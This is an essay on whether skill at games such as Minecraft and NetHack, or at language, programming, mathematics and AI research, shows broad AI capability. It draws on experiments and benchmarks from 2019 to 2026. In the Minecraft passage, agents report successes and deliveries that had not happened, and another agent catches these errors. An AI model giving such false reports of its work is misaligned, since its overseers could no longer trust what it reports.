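Chess doesn't teach children mathematics, so it would be odd if noughts and crosses taught it to a language model. This difference might be because the children could already use the reasoning they had, while the model couldn't.

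### Learned or drawn out

On this rival explanation, the model had already learned the relevant abilities from text, and playing games only trained it to use them. A base model's training text includes a vast number of worked solutions, but also forum arguments and shopping lists, and the model may continue a question in the style of any of them. Rewarding it for winning a game trains it to reason before it answers.

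Liu and colleagues' figures fit this well. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained Qwen model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. The model won only 0.2% of its games of Pig, a dice game. Pig depends heavily on luck, so the model was probably failing to produce usable moves. The ordinary instruction-trained version averaged 57.6% over six games, almost as much as the 59.5% of the version trained on games. The gains on the reasoning tests were also far smaller for models that already had more training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 1.4 points.

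The results on block scenes support the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues compared their model with six others built by training the same Qwen model on reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics. All six had also improved on block scenes, to between 65% and 83%. They are a rough active control group, though their makers used different methods and amounts of data. If training on almost anything produces a similar gain, Snake probably isn't the cause of the improvement.

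Other evidence suggests that the training does add something. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct Snake moves with random ones, the average score across mathematics, geometry and block scenes was 49.4%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 62.3% with the correct moves. Practice at producing long answers in the right format was therefore not enough to produce the gain. But the training may still have added no new ability, because correct feedback may be needed to draw out careful reasoning that the model could already do.

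The puzzle experiment is harder to explain away, because the untrained model also had 32 attempts at each problem. If training had only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve fairly often, the score over 32 attempts should have changed little. But a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has only about a 15% chance of solving it within 32, so the untrained model may have had the ability but rarely shown it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it is still "actively debated" both whether reinforcement learning carries over to other domains and whether it extends what a model can do.

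The zero-data experiment avoids the problem because its models had not been trained on any text. Some transfer between unrelated domains must therefore be possible without text. But predicting sequences and inferring simple rules are much easier tasks than competition mathematics.

Knowledge from text also complicates the results for games an agent hasn't trained on. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) describe an agent built on Google's Gemini model that follows instructions in many 3D games. They tested it on games left out of its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. It did better than the earlier SIMA agent but worse than people. This is good evidence that skill with the controls of one game carries over to another. It doesn't show that playing games taught the agent what a pickaxe is for, because Gemini had already learned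 about Minecraft from text before it was trained to play.

### What is left of the threshold

If simple games do teach general reasoning, there is no sign that a domain needs a minimum richness to teach it. Noughts and crosses is about as simple as games get, and Kuhn poker uses only three cards. A defender of Minecraft could reply that a richer game would teach more, and the gain Xie and colleagues got from combining two tasks gives that a little support. But richness would then be a matter of degree, and Minecraft would differ from chess only in how much it taught.

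If the games only draw out what a model learned from text, the experiments show very little about the games. In that case, the text was the rich domain, and noughts and crosses was a simple way to get the model to use what it had learned. Minecraft or a book of logic puzzles might work just as well.

Like the SPIRAL models, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Go is much richer than noughts and crosses, yet AlphaZero learned nothing it could use outside the game. The SPIRAL models wrote out their reasoning in English, so a habit such as checking every case could carry over to any problem stated in English, whereas AlphaZero's skill was in judging arrangements of stones. Dreamer, an agent that learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, also seems to have come out of its training as a specialist. How much of an agent's skill transfers seems to depend less on how rich the domain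 is than on whether the agent plays it using concepts that also apply elsewhere.

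## How machines came to beat Minecraft and NetHack

Several systems mined diamonds in Minecraft before any machine got near the Ender Dragon. Faldor and colleagues, whose own agents later killed the dragon, name Dreamer, Video PreTraining and Voyager among them. These three systems had very different abilities outside the game.

### Three ways to a diamond

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI released Video PreTraining in 2022. They wanted an agent to learn from the huge amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed. So they paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on those recordings to guess these inputs from video, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video from the web. A second network learned to play by imitating the labelled videos. After further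 training with rewards, it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a good human player about 20 minutes.

The finished network took in pictures of Minecraft and produced key presses and mouse movements, so it was no use for anything else. But the method could in principle work for any activity that people record on their screens.

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used GPT-4 instead of training a new network. GPT-4 chose the next task, wrote a program to do it, read any error messages and tried again. Voyager saved the programs that worked so that later ones could call them. For example, a routine for making a pickaxe could reuse one for chopping wood. The saved routines were useless outside Minecraft, and GPT-4 had not learned its other skills, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a contract, from the game.

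Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned without human examples. It trained a network to predict the results of possible actions and then practised using those predictions, with a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond. With the same method and settings, Dreamer could also master Atari games and control simulated robots. But each task needed its own newly trained network, so the one that mined diamonds could only play Minecraft.

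By 2025, mining a diamond in Minecraft was very poor evidence of what else a machine could do, because networks trained only on Minecraft had done it, and so had a program built around a general language model.

### A creeper and two dragons

Killing the dragon takes many more steps, and a longer game gives a player more chances to lose everything. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI reported a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played Minecraft for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, an exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest holding Astra's best equipment and the bed where it would return to life if it died. Astra then spent several hours growing potatoes. A player who has just lost everything does need food, though Tom's Hardware describes the farming as a human-like lapse in motivation.

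Another agent had already gone further than Astra in Minecraft when the article, published on 16 September, said that Astra had got further than any other AI system. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon on 15 September, at Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. A second project also reported a dragon kill, at Peaceful difficulty and in a fixed world of the kind speedrunners use. In both cases people had made the job easier by supplying tools or choosing the world.

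### Twenty-seven hours

Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether agents not built for Minecraft could pursue one goal for more than a day. In the experiment, reported in October 2026, they put four copies of Google's ordinary Gemini 4 Argon coding agent into a new, randomly generated world. The researchers wrote only one paragraph about the game, telling the agents to defeat the Ender Dragon and decide for themselves how to share the work. They also gave the agents general instructions to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in shared notes and report honestly, but provided no plan or ready-made skills.

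The agents acted through Mineflayer, a free library for controlling Minecraft characters that Voyager had also used, with an add-on that finds walking routes. One program might make the character walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. Half of the programs ran for 33.5 seconds or less. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent was reading, thinking or writing, which is dangerous at night in Minecraft.

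The players were called janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame. Ten minutes into the run, janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, and within a minute auratian answered with a different one. They still lit a portal to the Nether, the game's second dimension, after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

Endermen teleport towards anyone who looks at them, but they are nearly three blocks tall. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, which Endermen could not enter, and let them approach. After five and a half hours the team had 15 pearls. Bringing blaze powder home took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it.

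### Finding the stronghold

The stronghold, which contains the portal to the dragon's island, is underground and could be more than a kilometre away. When a player throws one of the "eyes" made from pearls and blaze powder, it flies a short way towards the nearest stronghold, showing its direction but not how far away it is. The agent janesick threw one eye, moved, threw another and recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds. It then calculated where the two flight paths, if extended, would cross.

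Minecraft gives a position on the map as two numbers, x and z. The first throw started at P₁ = (17.5, −164.5), and the eye flew in the direction U₁ = (0.324, −0.946). Each metre along that line therefore adds 0.324 to x and subtracts 0.946 from z. After t₁ metres, the line has reached P₁ + t₁U₁. The second throw gives another line in the same way, and the two cross where

P₁ + t₁U₁ = P₂ + t₂U₂.

This is two equations, one for x and one for z, with two unknowns, t₁ and t₂. Solving them gives a t₁ of about 1,280 metres, which puts the crossing at (432, −1376). The portal room was 43 metres away, at (463, −1406). Human speedrunners use the same trick, so the model's training data probably described it, but the model still had to turn the idea into a working program.

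The team then nearly lost the eyes when auratian drowned eight metres from bulicame while carrying all twelve. Two of the agents told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and it picked them all up with two and a half minutes to spare. The portal was ready 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

### Learning to fight the dragon

The fight took longer than everything before it, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game and wrote down rules: never wait on the platform where players arrive, approach the dragon only while it perches, and leave if the dragon gets stuck. The quickest way to leave was to jump into the void, because players who die reappear at their beds. At one point all four jumped within six minutes so that the game would unload the empty island and reset the dragon.

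About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that the team could reach them without a pickaxe by climbing a stack of dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes. Bulicame struck the final blow against the dragon 39 minutes later, when it was down to 2.5 of its own 20 health points.

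Almost any guide to the fight explains what the crystals do, and the paper acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. Even so, more than seven hours passed between the opening of the portal and auratian's message. The agents were evidently not just following a memorised guide, or they would have started with the crystals.

The agents were better at catching one another's mistakes. Janesick reported that it was coming back with twelve units of blaze powder one second after it had burned to death, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. One of auratian's programs once reported a success that had not happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. The agents also shared fixes. After gyldenia noticed a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items, all four agents wrote programs that worked around it, 655 in total.

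The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which the agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Processing text with the four players' models cost about $520 at Google's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. According to the paper, human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the game's main story. The speedrun record in a random world is under seven minutes.

### What the run made easier

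The interface removed much of what makes Minecraft hard for a machine. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, and its add-on plans routes around obstacles, which people do by eye. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, "remains much harder". They also chose Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

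In effect, Mineflayer turned Minecraft into a programming task, which suits a coding agent very well. This arrangement still passes the test that Aaronson applied to the waterfall, because the translator, Mineflayer, could not have won by itself. It can walk to a point or dig up a block, but it contains no strategy for killing a dragon. The agents did the planning, programming and teamwork. The run doesn't show whether they could also have handled the seeing and steering.

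It also can't show how often such a team would win. The paper describes a single run, the first the researchers tried, and one win doesn't quite rule out a success rate as low as 5%. More than a fifth of the programs ended in an error, and the server restarted six times from its latest saved copy of the world.

A fifth agent, which did not play, watched for cheating and found none. The researchers also found none in the sample of logs they reviewed. The players had a web search tool, but none of their programs made a network request, and neither their chat nor the fifth agent's report mentions a web source.

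### NetHack before 2026

The early successes in NetHack came from programs that followed hand-written rules. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus tried to explain why the median score of such programs in a 2021 competition was more than four times that of neural networks.

The first language models to try did even worse. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* test counts the start of the game as 0% progress and ascending as 100%. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average, 1.57%, and GPT-4o-mini averaged zero. In the best single game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the third level of a dungeon with more than fifty.

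Machines have won by three quite different routes, one in 2019 and two in 2026, and each relied on a different kind of access.

### Predicting the dice

A computer usually produces "random" numbers with a formula. Each number depends on what came before it, so a starting value called the seed determines the whole sequence. Anyone who works out the seed can predict every dice roll for the rest of the game.

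In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ used a cluster of rented computers to predict NetHack's random numbers. Prediction alone would only have warned it of bad luck. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) explains that the bot could also manipulate the sequence without using a game turn, so it could discard unlucky numbers harmlessly and act when a lucky one was due.

The bot won in 2,087 turns, and the whole game took 7 minutes and 15 seconds. According to the bot's own page, *SWAGGINZZZ*, a friend played the first six minutes while looking for a fountain. The win is still the fastest on one of the most popular public servers. NetHack's developers soon changed the game to prevent the trick, after which the bot could no longer win even at NetHack. Its victory was not a sign of careful planning or of any knowledge about krakens and cursed grease.

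### An agent that built its own tools

In January 2026 Kenny was trying to get language models to win NetHack by carefully building a harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. He thought a perfect harness was the way to win. For the run that succeeded in September, he let GPT-6 Astra build the harness and neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness showed Astra the text screen with some added structure, let it send several commands together, and left tedious jobs to ordinary code. Astra kept its notes in files so it didn't need to carry the whole game in one conversation.

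Astra played a dwarvish Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, on a public server. It nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns. Kenny calls the game "open book", and the material Astra could consult included NetHack's source code. The code gives a considerable advantage because it contains the exact odds of the game's random events, but many human players read it too. Ryan and colleagues call reading it practically a rite of passage.

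Kenny finds that a model can explain well how to deal with a particular monster and then fail to apply that knowledge in play. The Gemini agents seem to have had the same trouble with the dragon's crystals. Astra also faced permanent death, so any fatal mistake ended the attempt.

### Searching from saved states

Antithesis sells a tool that looks for faults in software by running it repeatedly with different inputs. The tool makes every run exactly repeatable, so it can return to an earlier moment and try something else. NetHack had interested the company's founders from the start, when one of them proposed building a testing program clever enough to beat the game. In November 2026 Ryan and colleagues announced that the tool could find a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. When it succeeded, it usually took less than two minutes.

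A player who can reload saved states can get much further without becoming any better at surviving. Suppose a character must get past 50 dangers and has an even chance of surviving each one. With a single life, the chance of surviving all 50 is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A player who can save the game after each danger needs only two tries per danger on average, or about 100 in all. This is why Küttler and colleagues ruled out reloading in their own tests.

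Search still needs guidance, because a character can be alive but already bound to die. One who has survived a kraken but lost all their food may starve an hour later, and searching onward from a game saved at that point wastes time. Antithesis's users describe part of a task and let the search fill in the rest. Here the users were AI agents, so the wins came from both the agents' knowledge and the ability to undo mistakes, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

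Antithesis has an interest in making its product look powerful. Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins, including Astra's, as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and easy characters, whereas their tool can win with any kind of character. They are right that one win in three attempts doesn't show reliability. But Astra was solving a harder problem, because it couldn't go back to an earlier point in the game after dying.

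### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire gives a more direct comparison between specialists and general models, because both have played it at its hardest settings. The player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards and chooses new cards along the way. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested general models on the game, which they had to play by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person would. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier.

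Two specialist programs have also learned to play Slay the Spire games. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes one that learned the original game much as AlphaZero learned chess. Kaneko (2026), in *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*, reports on AlphaDefect, which learned the 2026 sequel by reinforcement learning and looks ahead before it moves. The table's figures for general models and people come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

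| Player | Kind | Game and difficulty | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General | Original, easiest | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | Original, hardest | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | Original, hardest | 17% |
| Amber Eye | Specialist | Original, hardest, one character | 90% |
| Top human players | Human | Original, hardest | About 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | Sequel, hardest | 35% |
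| AlphaDefect | Specialist | Sequel, Ascension 10 | About 80% |
| Top human players | Human | Sequel, hardest | About 95% |

The specialists are far ahead of the general models, but the conditions favoured them. Amber Eye receives the state of the game as data, so it doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. It can consider up to 262,000 positions before each move. It plays only one of the game's characters, and it trained on 13.8 million games, which took about a month on a desktop computer. At an hour each, those games would take a person more than 1,500 years without sleep. This is what Chollet meant by buying skill with practice.

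Astra's results in the sequel suggest that it wasn't just repeating what it had read. The original game is nearly ten years old, so a language model may have read thousands of pages of advice about it. Far less has been written about the sequel, and Astra still won 35% of its games. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but a model that could only repeat old advice would probably have done much worse. Astra's play on the unfamiliar ARC games is similar evidence. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along.

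### The same victory by different routes

| Winner | Victory | What helped | Abilities outside the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Diamond in Minecraft | Long practice, with rewards along the way | None |
| Four Gemini agents | Ender Dragon | Exact information, control by program, Easy difficulty | Broad, and present beforehand |
| SWAGGINZZZ | NetHack | Predictable random numbers | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | NetHack | Source code, tools it wrote itself | Broad, and present beforehand |
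| Antithesis with AI agents | NetHack | Returning to saved states | The search can test other software; the agents' abilities came from elsewhere |
| Amber Eye | Slay the Spire | Millions of practice games, search before each move | None |

Amber Eye, a specialist system, shows that winning Slay the Spire doesn't require broad capability, as Deep Blue showed for chess. SWAGGINZZZ showed the same for NetHack, at least for the version whose random numbers could be predicted. One could reasonably reply that a game with such a flaw isn't the game people had in mind, and the developers did fix it.

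The Antithesis result mainly shows what becomes possible when mistakes have no consequences. Outside games, this matters only for work that someone can copy exactly and restart, such as software testing, where an engineer can run the same program a million times to find a fault. It doesn't help with handling a customer's complaint, because nobody can return to the start of the conversation and try again.

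Astra has broad abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes demonstrations of the model laying out a circuit board, looking for a flat and filling in an American tax return. The model had these abilities before it played NetHack, and people know about them because they tested them directly. Its win shows that they were enough for NetHack under the conditions Kenny allowed. It doesn't show that NetHack requires them or that playing NetHack teaches them.

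A general agent's win does provide some information about the agent itself. Faldor and colleagues argue, plausibly, that large software projects and business tasks demand the same long planning and coordination as the dragon run. It was also not obvious in advance that a coding agent could recover from hundreds of failures and still keep track of its goal. But that is still far from being able to do a job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that Astra roughly tied for first place. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, though, and the models did worst on open-ended tasks, such as designing an informative experiment.

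The figures from Slay the Spire even reverse the usual inference. Suppose that half the machines entering a tournament at the hardest setting are specialists that win 90% of their games, and half are general models that win 20%. If all we know is that some machine won its game, the chance that it is a general model is

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

The estimated chance that the machine was broadly capable was 0.5 before the game, so the win lowers it. A win at a harder setting isn't stronger evidence of broad capability if practice and search can overcome the extra difficulty.

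### One goal among thousands

A defender of the completeness claim can fairly reply that none of these systems has shown general competence within Minecraft. The claim is about what would follow if an agent had that competence, so it isn't refuted by Dreamer collecting a diamond, and wouldn't be by a specialist that killed the dragon. If killing the dragon counted as much as each of the 3,141 goals that Fan and colleagues listed, an agent that could do nothing else would score about 0.03%.

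I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it also means no one can cite the dragon as support for the claim.

The Gemini agents achieved one goal that the researchers had set. Their session continued for another day after the dragon died, but they ran only 56 more programs. Nobody had asked them to do anything else, so the low count isn't evidence of what they could or couldn't do, but the session left most of Minecraft untested.

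The obvious next experiment is to give the same agents, unchanged, a long series of requests from strangers. They would probably do well at goals that a program can check, and perhaps at building redstone calculators, which resembles the work they already do. Building a haunted house would be harder because the agents never see the game. Their teamwork is also weak evidence of how they would do on a server full of quarrelling people, because all four players were copies of one model with the same goal.

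Even if the Gemini agents succeeded at everything, the requirement reading would remain untested, because they were broadly capable to begin with. Testing it takes a specialist with a wide range of goals, and few people have tried to build one. The closest example Faldor and colleagues mention is STEVE-1, a 2023 agent that followed written instructions in Minecraft, but only for short tasks. If an extended version could do most of what is on Fan and colleagues' list but nothing outside Minecraft, the requirement reading would be false for that list.

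## Language, programming, mathematics and AI research as candidates

Some domains outside games already have a wide range of goals, because people do real work in them. Researchers and companies have made versions of the completeness claim for language, programming, mathematics and AI research. By late 2026, AI was good enough at all four for the results to count as evidence about the claim.

### Predicting the next word

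The claim about language rests on text compression. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed compression as a test for AI in 1999, and since 2006 Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia into a smaller file than anyone has before.

The better a program predicts text, the smaller the file it can compress that text into. If it gives a probability of p to the word that actually comes next, it needs about −log₂ p bits to record that word. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

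Mahoney used conversation to connect prediction to intelligence. A perfect predictor would know how likely a person is to give each possible reply to any question, so it could choose replies with the same frequencies and pass the Turing test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the simpler example of a detective novel cut off just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the name, a program has to make sense of the clues. Similarly, predicting the next move in a printed chess game or the next line of a chemistry paper takes some understanding of the subject.

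This argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but real predictors are only good on average, and an average can hide failures in cases like this one. Suppose the novel has 80,000 words and a good program needs about five bits to encode each, or 400,000 bits in all. With eight suspects, a program that gives each the same probability needs three bits to encode the murderer's name. A program that has worked out the answer and gives it a probability of 95% needs 0.07. Solving the murder therefore shortens the compressed novel by less than one part in 100,000, so a program could be an excellent predictor on average without ever solving a crime.

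So good prediction requires broad ability only if the standard is close to perfection or gives extra weight to words that are hard to predict. The argument holds up much better as a claim that learning to predict text teaches broad ability. The models that killed the dragon and won NetHack got most of their broad ability this way.

### Questions that people find easy

If text teaches a model about everything people write about, the model should be able to do things that any adult can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that any adult can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

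The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each group is based on a question that at least three of four people had answered correctly using only pen and paper, and that at least one leading model had got wrong at least once. Because the researchers picked questions that models had failed, the scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general.

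On a single try, the five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time. Under a stricter standard, a model had to answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each. The same five models met this standard for 86% of the groups on average. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the time. The actual rate is higher because a model tends to fail the same question repeatedly.

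Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models, and the most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to improve perception. When the researchers turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score on mathematics and step-by-step procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

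People's strengths and weaknesses were roughly the opposite of the models'. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest tasks, but the models were weak at both. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

A model can evidently absorb everything people have written about mugs and steam and still miscount the mugs in a picture. This is evidence against the idea that language contains every ability people have. It is only weak evidence against the completeness claim, because blind people can't count the mugs in a picture either, and they do many kinds of useful work.

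The failures with words were fewer but more informative. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed the condition that made that answer correct. The textbook answer usually follows the riddle in print, so a model trained to predict text learns to predict that answer.

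### Programs that can act on anything

Yampolskiy classified programming as AI-hard, and the start-up Poolside, founded in 2023, has based its business on the idea that software development is the best route to human-level AI. Computers control bank transfers, lathes, telescopes and telephones, so anyone who can write any program can act on all of them. The agents that killed the Ender Dragon in Minecraft acted entirely by writing code.

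Any task can be reduced to a programming task by asking for a program that does it. For example, a person who wants a joke explained can ask for a program that explains jokes. This translation adds only a few words to the request and doesn't solve any part of the task, so it passes the test that the waterfall example failed.

However, a programmer in 2026 can satisfy the request with ten lines of code that send the joke to a language model. The programmer needs no sense of humour, because somebody else has already solved the hard part. Similarly, payroll software contains a great deal of tax law, but the programmer may have copied all of it from a specification. How much a programmer has to know about the world depends on how much the client spells out. "Sort these invoices by date" requires very little knowledge, while "stop our customers leaving" requires much more, as in the bakery example.

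METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mostly measures well-specified work. It pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

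METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Progress on tasks like these has not led to a matching increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers who used the tools started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. Quartz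 (2026) reports a 20% increase in releases, compared with a 741% increase in lines of code.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is little use without more of the other. Suppose, to see how strong the effect is, that releasing software takes two equally important inputs, coding (A) and everything else (H). With that elasticity, output is

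(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Before AI, both inputs and output equal 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only 24%, and even infinitely fast coding would raise it by only 26%.

"Everything else" includes deciding what to build, checking that it works and finding people who want it. Finding those people may be the hardest, since Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. Programming looked like a test of broad ability because the job includes these tasks. The study shows that a great deal of skill at writing code can exist without the ability to do them. It doesn't show that AI is incapable of them, because people were still doing them, and the paper dates from May 2026, before the year's strongest models came out.

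### From formal proofs to general reasoning

Szegedy (2020) made the case for mathematics in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposing a system that translates ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Mathematicians write mostly in prose and symbols that a computer can't check. Once a proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, so the system can learn whether its reasoning was correct without asking a person. It can then repeat the process with harder material.

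This claim is about teaching and is narrower than the paper's title. Szegedy argues that the system could learn general-purpose reasoning "in all domains of mathematics and computer science". A 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019) adds that it could have far-reaching implications for writing software. Neither abstract claims that the system could handle social tasks such as calming an angry customer.

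Szegedy also predicted that autoformalization could produce a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" within a decade. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* raised the fair question of which humans set the standard. Six years after Szegedy's paper, AI systems matched or exceeded every human on at least some problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Levent Alpöge's proof with Claude ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reckons this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living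 mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

According to Williams, no language model had settled even a somewhat famous problem until May 2026. OpenAI then announced a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it was one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

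Earlier successes in AI mathematics came partly from specialized systems. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind developed from AlphaZero in 2022, discovered faster ways to multiply small matrices (tables of numbers) and could do nothing else. Claude is a general model that also drafts letters and repairs websites. OpenAI's system also seems to work from ordinary requests, at least for the hundreds of results the company released in October. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), most of those results came from a single prompt.

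The Riemann proof took months of guidance from an expert. In the letter Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is a broad range of knowledge but entirely within mathematics.

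It is therefore hard to say whether mathematics at this level requires a general system. By 2026 the leading companies had put most of their money into general models, so those models were likely to reach this level first whether or not generality was required. If a model trained only on mathematics proved theorems just as well, that would show that a narrow system can master mathematics, as one can master chess. The question will stay open until someone tries this on the same scale.

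### Tasks without a proof checker

Williams thinks the proofs might be a sign that superintelligence is close, or that we may instead live in a world where AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

Mathematics has the advantage that a program can check proofs. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, it can make 5,000 attempts, keep any that pass the checker, and have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If it has the same chance of writing a moving wedding speech, 5,000 drafts don't help unless somebody can pick out a good one. The checker can also reward every correct proof during training without a person reading any of them. Having a checker is a condition of access, like being able to reload a saved game of NetHack.

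Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports a similar gap. Agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and at working out what an adversary would do.

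In November METR added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results came out on the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

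The gap may not last. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though the gap can still widen if they improve faster on tasks that are easy to score. If models get good enough at judging speeches, they can provide some of the missing feedback themselves. Still, someone who had known in advance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 might well have predicted, wrongly, that it could also design a decent test for a chatbot.

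### An agent that builds the other agents

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Current forecasts often start with a narrower AI that is good at AI research and uses that skill to acquire all the others.

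The completeness claim for AI research is indirect. An agent that masters AI research doesn't need to know how to drive if it can build a system that drives. This is closer to a real reduction than anything in Minecraft, and it fits Chow's looser definition, which counts a problem as AI-complete if the methods that solve it would also solve the rest.

Building a solver takes more than research skill, however. Say a farmer wants a system that spots lameness in cows before she can see it herself. The agent will need:

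- data, meaning recordings of cows walking and a vet's diagnosis for each, which somebody may have to go out and collect
- compute, or enough chips to train the system and run it
- feedback on whether each early warning was right, which may take weeks to arrive
- physical trials in a wet barn, where lenses get dirty and cows walk in front of one another

If each round of trials takes six weeks and the system needs 20 rounds, the job takes 120 weeks, more than two years, however fast the agent runs. The agent could save time by simulating cows, or by starting from a model already trained on a lot of data about them. But if that model can already do most of the job, its breadth came from its earlier training and not from the agent's skill at research.

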